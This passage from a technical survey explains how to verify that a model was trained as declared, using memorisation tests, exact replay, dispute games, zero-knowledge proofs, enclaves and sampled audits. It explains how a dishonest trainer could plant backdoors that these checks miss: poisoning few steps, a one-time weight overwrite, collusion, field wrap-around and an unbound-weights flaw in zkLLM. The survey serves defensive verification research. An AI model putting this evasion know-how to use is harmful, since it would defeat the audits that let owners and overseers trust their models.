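M(x, θ) = (average loss on held-out examples) − (loss on x)

A high M means the model does better on x than on similar text it has never seen. M typically jumped at the first checkpoint after the model trained on x, then faded. If the trainer followed the declared order, examples from the latest segment should therefore show larger jumps than examples from elsewhere. If the order is false, only about half of the latest segment's examples will exceed the median jump.

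The same effect gives an upper limit on how much data the trainer skipped. Suppose the verifier finds the value below which 10% of the held-out examples' jumps fall, and only 1% of the examples the model trained on have jumps that low. If the trainer skipped half of a segment, the skipped half would behave like held-out text, and the share of the segment's examples below that value would rise to 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%. Dividing by 10% gives an upper limit of 0.55, slightly above the true skipped share of 0.5.

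These tests need only the loss on a sample of examples, which takes less compute than a gradient. With a 1% sample, they use 1.3% as much compute as the training run. The verifier then replays the segments that look suspicious, plus a few random ones. The random ones matter because no single segment would look unusual if a trainer had added data to all of them. The main experiment has 18 segments, so each replay adds 5.6% of the training run's compute.

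### The smallest changes the tests caught

The main experiment used the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early language model. Each segment contained about 490 million tokens. Choi and colleagues removed 5%, 50% or 95% of the data from segments, and the memorisation test consistently distinguished even the 5% removal from an honest run. The effect was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training. For the smallest model, with 70 million weights, the test gave no useful limit on the share of data skipped.

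Secret additions are harder to catch, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to use when testing the model's memory. Choi and colleagues added data to a single segment, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more data consisting of computer code. The memorisation test showed no difference in either case, but the weights had moved unusually far in the altered segment, and replaying it exposed the mismatch. With the 70-million-weight model, replay detected the smallest change in these experiments, an addition of one thirty-second of a segment (about 3%).

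A poisoning attack can use much less data than the 5% addition to GPT-2's data, which comes to about 25 million tokens. Souly and colleagues backdoored their models with 250 documents containing 420,000 tokens, which is less than one of GPT-2's batches and under 0.1% of a segment. Choi and colleagues did not test additions that small, and they say that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the trainer cannot commit in advance to data that does not exist yet.

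### Choosing between rival claims

In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) return to the question of who trained a model. They argue that earlier protocols kept failing because their designers relied on intuition about what forgers can do. In their formal model, the forger has the stolen weights and the honest trainer's data, knows the full training program, including its seed, and wants to spend less than the honest trainer did.

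The model limits the forger with two assumptions. The first is that no training program can reach the stolen weights with less computation than the honest one used, unless it uses those weights as a target. The second is that finding data that produces a chosen update takes more computation than running the training step once, unless the step gives the same result for any data. The model thus assumes an answer to the question about computation that Fang and colleagues left open.

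Under their assumptions, Chang and colleagues divide the forgeries that earlier checks would miss into those that manipulate the training program and those that use made-up data. They prove that a manipulated program leaves less information about the training data in the checkpoints than an honest one does. Made-up data does not resemble real data. In both cases, a verifier should struggle to reconstruct realistic data from the log.

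The scheme compares rival claimants' training logs without requiring them to hand over their training data. From each log, the verifier constructs a small set of artificial images that would steer a network along the recorded path. It trains three new networks on each set, tests them on real images, and awards the model to the claimant whose set produces the most accurate networks.

Chang and colleagues tested seven forged logs, covering four kinds of attack, with three network designs on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a harder collection with a hundred classes. With the largest artificial sets (500 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for CIFAR-100), the honest log always produced higher accuracy, between 1.07 and 1.41 times that of the best forgery. With 10 or 100 artificial images on CIFAR-10, the best forgery produced higher accuracy than the honest log in every case they report, so a badly chosen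 setting could give the thief ownership of the model.

### Why an ownership proof does not exclude poison

A trainer who plants a backdoor has still trained the model, so they could win an ownership dispute with a truthful log. Chang and colleagues' contest would not reveal the backdoor, because it ranks rival claims by accuracy on ordinary images, which a backdoor barely changes.

A thief is also easier to catch by random replay than a poisoner. A thief who has not done the training must invent most of the log. If nine in ten intervals are invalid, and replay always detects an invalid one, replaying a single random interval exposes the forgery with probability 90%. The bank's dishonest trainer might compute 5,940 of the 6,000 steps correctly and poison the other 60. With checkpoints every ten steps and the poison in six of the 600 intervals, a verifier that replays 20 random intervals misses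 all six about 82% of the time. Picking the intervals with the largest movements may do even worse, since a gradient step on altered images need not be unusually large. If none of the poisoned intervals is among those picked, the verifier never replays a poisoned step.

In other respects the bank is better placed than a court deciding who owns a model. It has its own copy of the images, which rules out the altered data that Zhang and colleagues' forgeries needed. It also chooses the learning rate and other settings, which a claimant would report in an ownership dispute. But the bank cannot remove the tolerance by writing a stricter contract.

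## Exact replay on different hardware and narrowing a dispute to one step

A replay check needs a tolerance only because two honest machines can run the same training step and get slightly different weights. If all honest machines produced identical bits, the verifier could compare 32-byte hashes instead of measuring the distance between weights, and a mismatch would show that somebody had not followed the specified training procedure. Several research groups have built training software that produces identical bits on different machines, though most of it slows training down.

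### Why honest machines disagree

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds the result of every addition to a value it can represent, so the order of additions can change the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three 16-bit numbers: 65,504, −65,504 and 1. Adding the first two gives 0, and adding the 1 then gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first should give −65,503, but 16-bit numbers of that size are 32 apart, so the result rounds to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

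Each entry in a gradient is a sum of many products. A graphics processor (GPU) splits such sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different GPU models split them differently. Badash and colleagues found that the matrix units in NVIDIA's Ampere chips add eight products to a running total and then another eight, while those in the later Hopper chips add all 16 at once.

Training software usually offers deterministic settings, but these only make results repeatable on the same machine. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) used these settings on three NVIDIA GPUs (an A40, a Titan XP and an RTX 2080 Ti), with the same software version and seed, and still got different weights on each.

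### Recording how the trainer rounded

Srivastava and colleagues' remedy relies on the fact that discrepancies start in the last few digits. The trainer computes each layer in 64-bit precision and rounds the output to 32 bits, both when running the network and when computing gradients. This usually removes the difference between two machines, but not when their values fall on opposite sides of the midpoint between two neighbouring 32-bit numbers. For example, if the values were rounded to whole numbers, a trainer who got 2.4999 would round to 2, while an auditor who re-ran the job and got 2.5001 would round to 3.

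The trainer therefore keeps a rounding log with an entry of "up", "down" or "ignore" for every value. Here the entry is "down", so the auditor also rounds to 2. The trainer writes "ignore" when a value is already very close to a representable number. If the trainer had 2.9999 and the auditor 3.0001, both would round to 3 without the log, but an "up" entry would make the auditor round to 4.

Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch on CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned the 117-million-weight version of GPT-2 on Shakespeare. For every pairing of the three GPUs, the auditor reproduced the trainer's weights exactly. With rounding but no log, the machines' results still diverged.

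Even with five entries packed into each byte and the file compressed, the log took 96 MB per step for ResNet-50 and 20 MB for GPT-2. At that rate, the log for all 100 epochs of the ResNet-50 run, about 78,000 steps, would fill 7.5 terabytes. The auditor needed only about 25 of the 456 million entries per step, but nobody knows in advance which ones. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that the GPT-2 log takes less than 1/140 of the space needed to save the model at every step. However, they put the saved model at 2.78 GB, and 117 million four-byte weights take only 0.47 GB, so the log would take about 1/23 of the space needed to save the weights. For ResNet-50, the log is about as large as the weights.

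A dishonest trainer could also misuse the log by choosing which way to round near midpoints. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this cannot plant an arbitrary backdoor, because the trainer must still use the declared data and settings. They also found that changing the GPU moved the final weights by 1.1 units, compared with 133 for changing the data order. They leave the effect of deliberate rounding choices to future work. As written, their correction rule makes the auditor follow "up" and "down" entries without checking that its own value is near a midpoint. An auditor should add that check, since otherwise the trainer could shift almost any value by one unit in its last place.

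### Finding the disputed step

Suppose a trainer and an auditor have each fingerprinted the model after every step of a 1,000,000-step run, and their final fingerprints differ. Each has committed to all its fingerprints with the root of a Merkle tree, so neither can change them. They compare fingerprints for step 500,000. If these match, the disagreement lies in the second half of the run, and they compare step 750,000. If not, it lies in the first half, and they compare step 250,000.

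Each round halves the disputed stretch of training, so about 20 rounds narrow a dispute over a million steps to a single step that both parties began with the same weights and finished with different ones. A referee re-runs that step to see who is wrong. The parties exchange a few kilobytes of fingerprints, and the referee does one millionth of the work of training.

Srivastava and colleagues adapted this game from research on blockchains. An auditor who makes a false accusation loses when the referee re-runs the step, and a trainer who refuses to reveal a fingerprint in time fails the audit. Their algorithm fingerprints only the weights, but with an optimiser such as AdamW it would have to fingerprint the optimiser state too.

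### From one step to one operation

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) includes the optimiser state and further reduces the referee's work. It uses refereed delegation, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum had developed for ordinary computer programs. The owner gives the same job to at least two trainers, and a referee with little computing power settles any disagreement.

Fingerprinting a model with 8 billion weights and its optimiser state takes about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 chip, so doing it after every step is slow. In Verde, the trainers instead save, say, 100 checkpoints and send the referee all their fingerprints at once. They then re-run the stretch before the first mismatch, saving another 100 checkpoints closer together, and repeat. For a million steps, the disputed stretch shrinks from 10,000 steps to 100 and then to one. That takes three rounds instead of 20, and each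 trainer repeats about 1% of the run. Storing 100 checkpoints of the 8-billion-weight model takes about 3.2 terabytes, even without the optimiser state.

Even one step of a large model may be too much for the referee, so a second phase searches within the step. The trainers list its operations in an agreed order, with fingerprints of the numbers that enter and leave each one, and the referee finds the first entry that differs. What happens next depends on the difference:

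- **The operation or its connections:** the referee compares them with the model the owner specified.
- **An input:** the referee checks which fingerprint matches the agreed checkpoint, the training data or the output of an earlier operation.
- **An output:** the referee re-runs the operation, or splits it into smaller ones and continues the search.

If the bank's dishonest trainer had brightened a pixel in one image, the search would end at an input. The referee could see that the altered batch didn't match the bank's own images without running any part of the network. When a computation is in dispute, the referee has to re-run one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

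### Making every operation reproducible

Verde has no rounding log, so honest trainers must get identical results on their own. Gensyn, the company behind Verde, explains in *Verde Verification System In Production* that small differences grow during training. Fingerprints that tolerate such differences would therefore not solve the problem. Gensyn instead wrote RepOps, a library that fixes the order of additions. When RepOps multiplies two matrices, the GPU can compute many entries of the result in parallel, but it adds the products within each entry in a set order. The 2025 version worked only with 32-bit numbers on a single GPU.

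Gensyn has since used RepOps on a much larger run. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports training a language model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, in 80,957 steps on 48 GPUs. An auditor can replay any step on a single machine, including one with an ordinary processor or an Apple graphics chip, and compare the result with a published fingerprint.

This required fixing more than the order of additions within each GPU. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice, and some treat numbers very close to zero as zero. RepOps uses one rule for each case. It also computes every random number directly from the seed and a position in the sequence, since the built-in generators on different chips can give different numbers from the same seed. Donaghy and colleagues made the data order independent of the number of GPUs and fixed the order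 in which the GPUs combine their gradients. The auditor's machine then works through the 48 GPUs' shares of the work one at a time.

With 16-bit arithmetic, reproducible training on eight GPUs was 12.2 times slower than standard software. Donaghy and colleagues therefore did most of the matrix arithmetic with 8-bit integers, which cut the slowdown to 6.8 times on eight GPUs and 5.2 times on 48. These figures exclude the time spent fingerprinting the model, which the team did after every step of the real run. With that time included, the slowdown on 48 GPUs was 6.7 times. The 8-bit model's final loss was also about 0.2 higher than that of an ordinary 16-bit version trained on the same recipe.

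### Keeping the fast hardware operations

Badash and colleagues imitate the trainer's GPU without changing the trainer's software. They sent chosen numbers through NVIDIA's matrix units to work out how the hardware groups additions and discards digits, then wrote programs that do the same on an ordinary processor. In a test, these programs exactly reproduced all 100,000 random 16-by-16 matrix multiplications. The auditor only needs to know which GPU the trainer used. However, they have not yet applied the method to a whole model, which would also require reproducing more complicated operations.

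Another way to get identical results is to avoid rounding during the sum, which makes its order irrelevant. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this for a format that stores numbers in about four bits. The hardware adds up products of these numbers in a 24-bit space, and in the paper's tests 99.2% of the sums fitted without rounding. CertiSum uses checks that need little computation to identify sums that are certain to be exact, keeps the hardware's answer for those, and recomputes the others. For some parts of training, such as attention, it uses slower exact routines throughout.

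In 200-step runs of a model with 8 billion weights, AMD and NVIDIA GPUs produced identical weights and optimiser states. On the AMD GPUs, the results also stayed identical when Rhyner and colleagues changed how they divided the work. Fixing the order of operations alone would not have made the AMD and NVIDIA results match, because the two manufacturers' GPUs round intermediate results differently.

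The reported slowdowns use different baselines, so they give only a rough comparison:

| System | Training job | Slowdown | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 1.2× for the trainer, 1.3× for the auditor | No rounding or logging |
| Srivastava and colleagues | GPT-2 fine-tuning | 1.4× for the trainer, 1.7× for the auditor | No rounding or logging |
| Arun and colleagues | Llama, 1 billion weights | 1.7× on an A100 GPU, 4.7× on a smaller T4 | Standard 32-bit software |
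| Arun and colleagues | Llama, 8 billion weights, fine-tuning | 2.3× | Standard 32-bit software |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Open-1B | 5.2× to 6.8×, without fingerprinting | Standard 16-bit software |
| Rhyner and colleagues | Three models, 8 to 14 billion weights | 1.1× to 1.6× with larger inputs | The same 4-bit format without exact sums |

CertiSum's result is the most encouraging for large models because it was still faster than ordinary 16-bit training with larger inputs. But the test lasted only 200 steps, and an owner can use CertiSum only if the chips support the 4-bit format and the model trains well in it.

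### Fewer misses, but somebody has to check

Exact matching brings the detection rate d for a checked step close to 1. It can expose a single altered image, a far smaller change than any that Choi and colleagues detected. A poisoned step that changes the weights also changes their fingerprint, so it would pass only if the check itself were compromised. The chance of accepting a dishonest step, 1 − vd, is then roughly 1 − v, so almost all the remaining risk comes from unchecked steps. False rejections also become rare, although a hardware fault that flips one bit could make an honest trainer fail.

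Verde's guarantee requires at least one honest party to run the whole job. If both of the bank's trainers return the same backdoored network, their fingerprints match and no dispute begins. Arun and colleagues warn that trainers might collude or rent machines in the same data centre. The scheme from Srivastava and colleagues likewise needs one honest auditor, and the client calls an auditor when it suspects foul play. A well-hidden backdoor gives the bank no reason for suspicion, so the bank would have to order an audit of every model.

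Having two trainers do the same training at least doubles the computation. If each uses 1.7 times the normal amount, together they use 3.4 times as much as one unverified run. Random audits backed by deposits need less computation, but they leave some steps unchecked.

Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing the audit of Open-1B among many volunteers, because the run used 1,334 GPU-days, or more than three and a half years on one GPU. Every step needs at least one honest checker. If the volunteers picked steps at random, they would need about 960,000 checks on average to cover all 80,957 steps, nearly 12 times as many as a coordinated audit would need.

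An exact replay also reproduces any fault in software that both parties share. While developing Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues found that one of their routines wrongly returned zero for part of the gradient. A replay with the same routine would have matched the original run exactly. To rule out such faults, or tampering, an auditor has to inspect the library or write an independent version that gives identical results. RepOps is proprietary, which makes either task harder for outsiders.

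The auditor also needs access to the training data and the model's weights. A company that fine-tunes its own secret model for customers might share those weights with few auditors or none.

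## Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

A company that keeps its weights secret can still prove how it trained them. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the trainer publishes commitments to the data and the final weights, and a proof that running the declared training program on that data produces those weights. The proof reveals neither the data nor the weights. Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) defined this kind of proof in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* and built a system for a simple model.

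The chance that a false claim passes is negligible in the cryptographer's sense. Liang and colleagues put it at about 1 in 10³⁸ for their proof of a model's test score. The standard argument for secrecy, used in *zkDL* (2023), an early system for neural networks, relies on a program called a simulator. The simulator is given only whether the training was correct, yet it produces messages that nobody can feasibly tell apart from a real proof. A verifier therefore learns nothing from the real proof except that the claim is true. The proof doesn't hide the data from the trainer, so the bank's company would still see the cheque images.

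### Training as whole-number arithmetic

Proof systems calculate in a finite field, usually the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. Results wrap around at p, like hours on a clock. If p is 101, then 60 + 50 = 9. Training uses fractions, so the trainer first has to scale them and round them to whole numbers, a method called fixed-point arithmetic. For example, with a scale of 100, the numbers in the weight update 0.50 − 0.1 × 0.20 become 50, 10 and 20. The product 10 × 20 = 200 has been scaled twice, so the trainer divides it by 100 to get 2. The result, 50 − 2 = 48, represents the new weight of 0.48.

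Additions and multiplications translate directly into equations in the field. Rounding and functions such as the exponential do not, so many systems handle them with a lookup table. The table lists every permitted input with its output, and the trainer proves that each input-output pair it used is in the table.

### Checking a long sum with two random numbers

Most of the arithmetic in training consists of sums of products. The sum-check method lets a verifier check such a sum without adding it up. Suppose the trainer claims that one entry of a gradient is

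1×5 + 2×6 + 3×7 + 4×8 = 70

We can label the four terms (x, y) = (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The formula 1 + 2x + y then gives the left-hand factors 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 5 + 2x + y gives the right-hand factors 5, 6, 7 and 8. The trainer claims that g(x, y) = (1 + 2x + y)(5 + 2x + y) adds up to 70 over the four labels. The check works because these formulas can also be evaluated when x and y take values other than 0 and 1.

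1. The trainer adds up g over y alone and sends the result, s(x) = 8x² + 28x + 17.
2. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 17 + 53 = 70. It then draws a random x, say 3, and computes s(3) = 173.
3. The trainer sends t(y) = g(3, y) = y² + 18y + 77.
4. The verifier checks that t(0) + t(1) = 77 + 96 = 173, draws a random y, say 10, and computes t(10) = 357.
5. The verifier puts x = 3 and y = 10 into the two original formulas, gets 17 and 21, and confirms that 17 × 21 = 357.

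If the trainer claims 71 instead, it has to send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 71, so it cannot send the true s(x). Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points. Unless the verifier draws one of those points, the trainer starts the next round with another false value, and the verifier's calculation in step 5 exposes it. The chance of escaping detection is at most 2/p per round, or 4/p in all. Real systems do all this arithmetic in the field, often with a prime p about 256 bits long, which makes that chance less than 1 in 10⁷⁵.

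Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million products takes 20 rounds. But step 5 would be slow if the verifier had to build formulas from a million numbers. The trainer therefore commits to the numbers beforehand with a polynomial commitment, and can then prove the formula's value at any point the verifier picks. If the bank's trainer computed a gradient from an image with a brightened pixel, the value at a random point would almost certainly not match the committed batch.

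To prove a whole training step, the trainer links many sum-checks, which turn a claim about one layer's output into a claim about its input, and so on back to the data and the old weights. The trainer can also derive the "random" numbers from a hash of its own earlier messages, which makes the proof a single file that anyone can check later.

### Folding many steps into one proof

The bank wants a single proof instead of 6,000 separate ones. Checking a proof is a short computation, so the trainer can also prove that a check would succeed. The proof for step 2 shows that step 2 was correct and that a verifier would accept the proof for step 1. The proof for step 3 shows that step 3 was correct and that a verifier would accept the proof for step 2. This continues through every step, so the last proof covers the whole run.

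*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system built on this principle. For VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, the proof was 1.36 MB and took 103 milliseconds to verify, regardless of the number of training steps.

Folding saves the verifier time, but the trainer still has to prove every step. Kaizen took 22 minutes to prove one step on 16 images. Liang and colleagues give lower figures from the published version, with 882 seconds for proving and 218 for commitments. Proving one pass through the bank's 60,000 images in batches of 16 would take 38 days, even at 882 seconds a step.

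*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) reduced this to 70 seconds per step for a recurrent network, which reads text one character at a time and carries information forward. The table shows how proofs have developed since 2023. Its prover times are not directly comparable because the systems prove different things on different hardware.

| System | Model | What the proof covers | Prover time | Proof size | Verifier time |
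|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | Whole run | 70 minutes in all | Under 350 MB | 27 seconds |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024 | Image classifier, 10 million weights | Whole run | 22 minutes per step | 1.36 MB | 0.1 seconds |
| Li and Fan, 2025 | Recurrent network, 12 million weights | Whole run | 70 seconds per step | 165 kB | 0.02 seconds |
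| Liang and colleagues, 2026 | Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | One evaluation, no training | 41 to 59 seconds | 17 to 20 MiB | Under 0.5 seconds |

Logistic regression, the model in the top row, is little more than a weighted sum of the inputs. Training it on 262,144 records took about one second, or 11.5 seconds in the finite field. The proof took 70 minutes, roughly 4,200 times as long as ordinary training. Most of that time went on data checks, which the trainer could reuse for another model.

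The system in the bottom row handles much larger models, but it proves only a finished model's test score, not any training steps. Liang and colleagues also timed the operations separately on artificial inputs and added up the results. The same method gives 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights.

### Using the finished model as a shortcut

A trainer can sometimes prove that a model is correct without retracing how it was built. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) does this for XGBoost, a widely used library that builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Ordinary training builds each tree from the top, sorting the examples into smaller and smaller groups. Proving that this sorting was done correctly while keeping it hidden takes a lot of computation.

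ZKBoost starts from the finished trees. It works out which leaf each example reaches, adds up the training statistics from the leaves towards the root, and checks that every split was the best available. It can check many trees at once. No earlier system proved full XGBoost training, so Melissaris and colleagues compared a simpler version of ZKBoost with Sparrow, a system for random forests, and found that the simpler version was 3 to 6 times faster.

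*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) also avoids proving the whole training process, by showing that the final model is close to the best possible one. This is useful for simple models with a single best solution. But a neural network's training loss has many low points, and a model with a backdoor can be at one of them, so the bank still needs the trainer to prove the training steps.

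### What a proof costs for a language model

For large models, researchers have focused on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that proves all parts of a LoRA step, including the gradient computation, for models with up to 13 billion weights.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, ran this system on a model with 7 billion weights and compared it with ordinary training software on the same machine. Proving one step took 38 seconds with 64 tokens of text, which was 5,000 times as long as the step itself, and 253 seconds with 2,048 tokens, which was 11,100 times as long. With 2,048 tokens, fine-tuning for 1,000 steps would take 23 seconds, and proving those steps would take 70 hours.

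Checking was also slow. The verifier took 12 to 40 seconds per step, roughly 1,500 to 2,100 times as long as running the step. An owner who is allowed to see the weights and has a suitable GPU would do better to replay the step. The proof is worth having when the verifier is not allowed to see the weights. Folding should also help, since the owner would check one proof for the whole run. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* takes that approach, and Xia and colleagues list its proving time as 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs and its verification time as under 200 milliseconds.

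Proving is slow partly because most provers work on 256-bit numbers in software and don't use the GPU's special circuits for multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. The trainer also has to account for every intermediate value in the computation. For one LoRA step of the 7-billion-weight model, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and it fits on an 80 GB card only by handling one layer at a time.

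In Xia and colleagues' tests, proving values of the frozen weights took about 11.5 seconds per step, regardless of the length of the text. The trainer can also reuse its commitment to those weights throughout the run. In full training, all the weights change at every step, so the trainer would need a new commitment each time.

### How a sound proof system can still accept tampering

A cryptographic proof's negligible error applies only to the equations that the programmers wrote. If those equations leave something out, a dishonest trainer can exploit the omission every time.

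Wrap-around is one source of such gaps. In a field with p = 101, values return to 0 after 100, so a trainer who pushes an intermediate value past 100 can make a large number look small, and a false comparison may then pass. Melissaris and colleagues warn that this could make a model look properly trained when it was not, and that the problem affects machine-learning proofs in general. Their system checks that values stay within the permitted range.

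Xia and colleagues found a simpler gap in a reworked public release of zkLLM, a system for proving that a language model computed its output correctly. The program rejected truncated inputs and corrupted intermediate values, but it still accepted the proof when they altered only the weights, because the code did not tie the weights' values to the claim. The detection rate d for that attack was zero, regardless of the theorem behind the system. An owner who relies on a cryptographic proof therefore needs an audit of both the equations and the verifier's code.

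### The gap between the proof and the GPU

GPUs train large models with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and let the decimal point move. The proofs described so far use fixed-point numbers. If a trainer runs the job normally on a GPU and then proves a fixed-point version, the proof covers a different computation, whose weights will not match those from the GPU run.

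The trainer can solve this by delivering the fixed-point model. For decision trees, Melissaris and colleagues found that their fixed-point XGBoost stayed within about one percentage point of the standard version's accuracy. Xia and colleagues say it is an open question whether such formats work as well for training large neural networks. If the bank accepts the floating-point weights instead, the proof does not cover the file it received, and the bank would need a tolerance to decide whether the two models are close enough.

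The theoretical paper *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) builds the tolerance into the proof itself by replacing each exact comparison in the sum-check method with an approximate one. In the example above, the verifier would accept the first message if s(0) + s(1) were within a small distance δ of 70. The prover and verifier can then use ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

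In the exact method, a false claim stays false unless the trainer gets a lucky draw. Approximate checks add another way to cheat, because a trainer whose initial claim is wrong by a large amount Δ can reduce the error a little in each round until it falls below δ. Bitan and colleagues prove that this rarely succeeds when Δ is much larger than δ, and they describe a cheating strategy that comes close to the limit they prove.

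How much larger Δ has to be depends on the sum. By their simplest theorem for real numbers, the verifier rejects with probability at least one half once the error exceeds a threshold, which is proportional to the rounding error but grows exponentially with the number of rounds times the degree of the polynomials. A sum of a million products takes 20 rounds with polynomials of degree 2, which gives 20 × 2 = 40, so the 16-bit numbers common in training would be far too coarse. Repeating the check ten times with fresh random numbers lowers the chance of missing such an error to about one in a thousand, but doesn't lower the threshold.

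A single sum is still a long way from a neural network. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, extend the method to layered circuits, in which every operation adds or multiplies two results from the layer before. Their protocol has two thresholds:

- If the claimed output is within Δ₀ of the exact answer, the verifier always accepts an honest trainer.
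- If it is more than Δ away, the verifier rejects with high probability.

The protocol gives no guarantee between the two thresholds, and a dishonest trainer's deviation could be small enough to fall in that range. Errors can also build up from layer to layer. To prevent this, Das and colleagues set the tolerances backwards from the input and place every point the verifier queries on a circle in the complex plane, where their error bounds hold. The precision their theorem requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Treating all 6,000 of the bank's steps as one circuit would therefore be impractical, and the trainer would have to prove them in shorter stretches.

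Both results are mathematical and have no working software. They also cover only additions and multiplications, so a trainer would have to use these to approximate other functions, such as the exponential.

### A design for the largest training runs

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a design for proofs that exactly follow the GPU's own 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Nobody has yet built it.

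Before training, the developer would commit to the model's architecture, starting weights and data. During the run, it would hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step, while a device owned by the auditor recorded the traffic between machines to stop the developer from committing to a run that never took place. Once the developer could no longer change the record, the auditor would pick steps at random. The developer would re-run them on its own GPUs and prove that sampled entries of the result follow from the committed values. It would produce these proofs with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a program that can prove other programs ran correctly, extended with instructions for floating-point arithmetic.

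Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights. They compare this with an earlier estimate that existing methods make training about 500,000 times as expensive. The comparison favours their design because the 2% to 10% excludes the cost of generating the proofs and the design proves only a sample of the work. Most of the added cost comes from making the GPUs' results repeatable, which added 1.6% to 8.2% to the running time in tests with a 7-billion-weight model. The developer would also need 81 terabytes to store the weights from the latest 100 steps.

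They list 13 unsolved problems and expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

### Trusted execution environments

Trusted hardware avoids most of this mathematics. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a processor that isolates a program from everything else on the machine. If it works as intended, even the company that owns the computer cannot alter the program while it runs or read its data. The bank could therefore keep its images secret from the trainer, which it could not do with a zero-knowledge proof.

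The bank learns what ran through remote attestation:

1. The processor hashes the training program as it loads it into the enclave.
2. The program hashes the data it receives, trains the model and hashes the final weights.
3. The processor signs a statement that contains these fingerprints, using a secret key that belongs to that chip.
4. The bank checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with those of its own program, its images and the file it received.

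With trusted hardware, nobody has to repeat the computation, so the bank needs no tolerance and the trainer can use any number format. But the bank has to trust the manufacturer, the chip's design and the secrecy of its keys. It must also trust that the trainer, who has physical access to the machine, cannot break the isolation. Under a replay check, an attacker risks being caught with each poisoned step. Somebody who extracts a signing key can sign any statement, so every poisoned step in every run would pass until the manufacturer or the bank stopped trusting that key.

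A simpler approach uses a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip found in most servers. Aguirre and Millet describe a demonstration, AICert, in which the TPM records fingerprints of the firmware, the startup software and critical system files, then ties the training code and data to the final weights. This works for software that drives ordinary GPUs. A TPM records what started on the machine but does not isolate the program afterwards, so an attacker who breaks into the running system could interfere with it without changing the record.

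AICert covers only fine-tuning on Microsoft's Azure cloud with publicly available data, and no outside party had audited it when Aguirre and Millet published it in 2024. They write that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they also list poisoned data as a problem they have not addressed. The more cautious statement is right, because a signature over declared data is valid even if that data is poisoned.

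Training wholly inside a CPU enclave gives stronger isolation but rules out using the GPU. NVIDIA rates its A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, while a 24-core server processor without special matrix circuits can do at most about 4 trillion 32-bit operations per second. At these peak speeds, training would take roughly 80 times as long on the CPU, not counting the time the enclave spends encrypting its memory. The real slowdown depends on the model and on how much of its data fits in protected memory.

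Some newer GPUs also have a protected mode, and Aguirre and Millet planned to support Azure's version next. That would remove most of the slowdown, but it would make the owner depend on the GPU maker's security too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle for agreements between countries, since a handful of companies control the designs. They estimate that developing and installing chips made for verification would take six to ten years. An owner who has only CPU enclaves can let the trainer use ordinary GPUs and have the enclave re-run a sample of the steps, but this leaves the other steps unchecked.

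## Checking only part of the run: sampled steps, blocks and layers

A verifier that re-runs only some of the training steps can still catch an attack that needs many of them. As before, a single dishonest step passes with probability 1 − vd, where v is the audit rate and d the detection rate. If the verifier picks steps independently and its errors are also independent, m dishonest steps all pass with probability (1 − vd)ᵐ. A single rejection exposes the trainer, so the chance of catching the attack is

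P(caught) = 1 − (1 − vd)ᵐ

The table applies this formula with d at 90%.

| Dishonest steps (m) | Caught when v = 10% | Caught when v = 100% | Audit rate needed to catch 95% of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 90% | Impossible |
| 2 | 17% | 99% | 86% |
| 10 | 61% | Almost always | 29% |
| 50 | 99% | Almost always | 6.5% |

Sampling therefore helps attackers most when they need few steps. At any audit rate, the chance of catching a one-step attack is at most d, and some attacks need only one step. For example, a trainer who controls the machines could overwrite the weights once with a backdoored version and compute every other step honestly. Exact replay would detect the edit if that step were checked, but when v is 10%, the chance of checking it is only one in ten.

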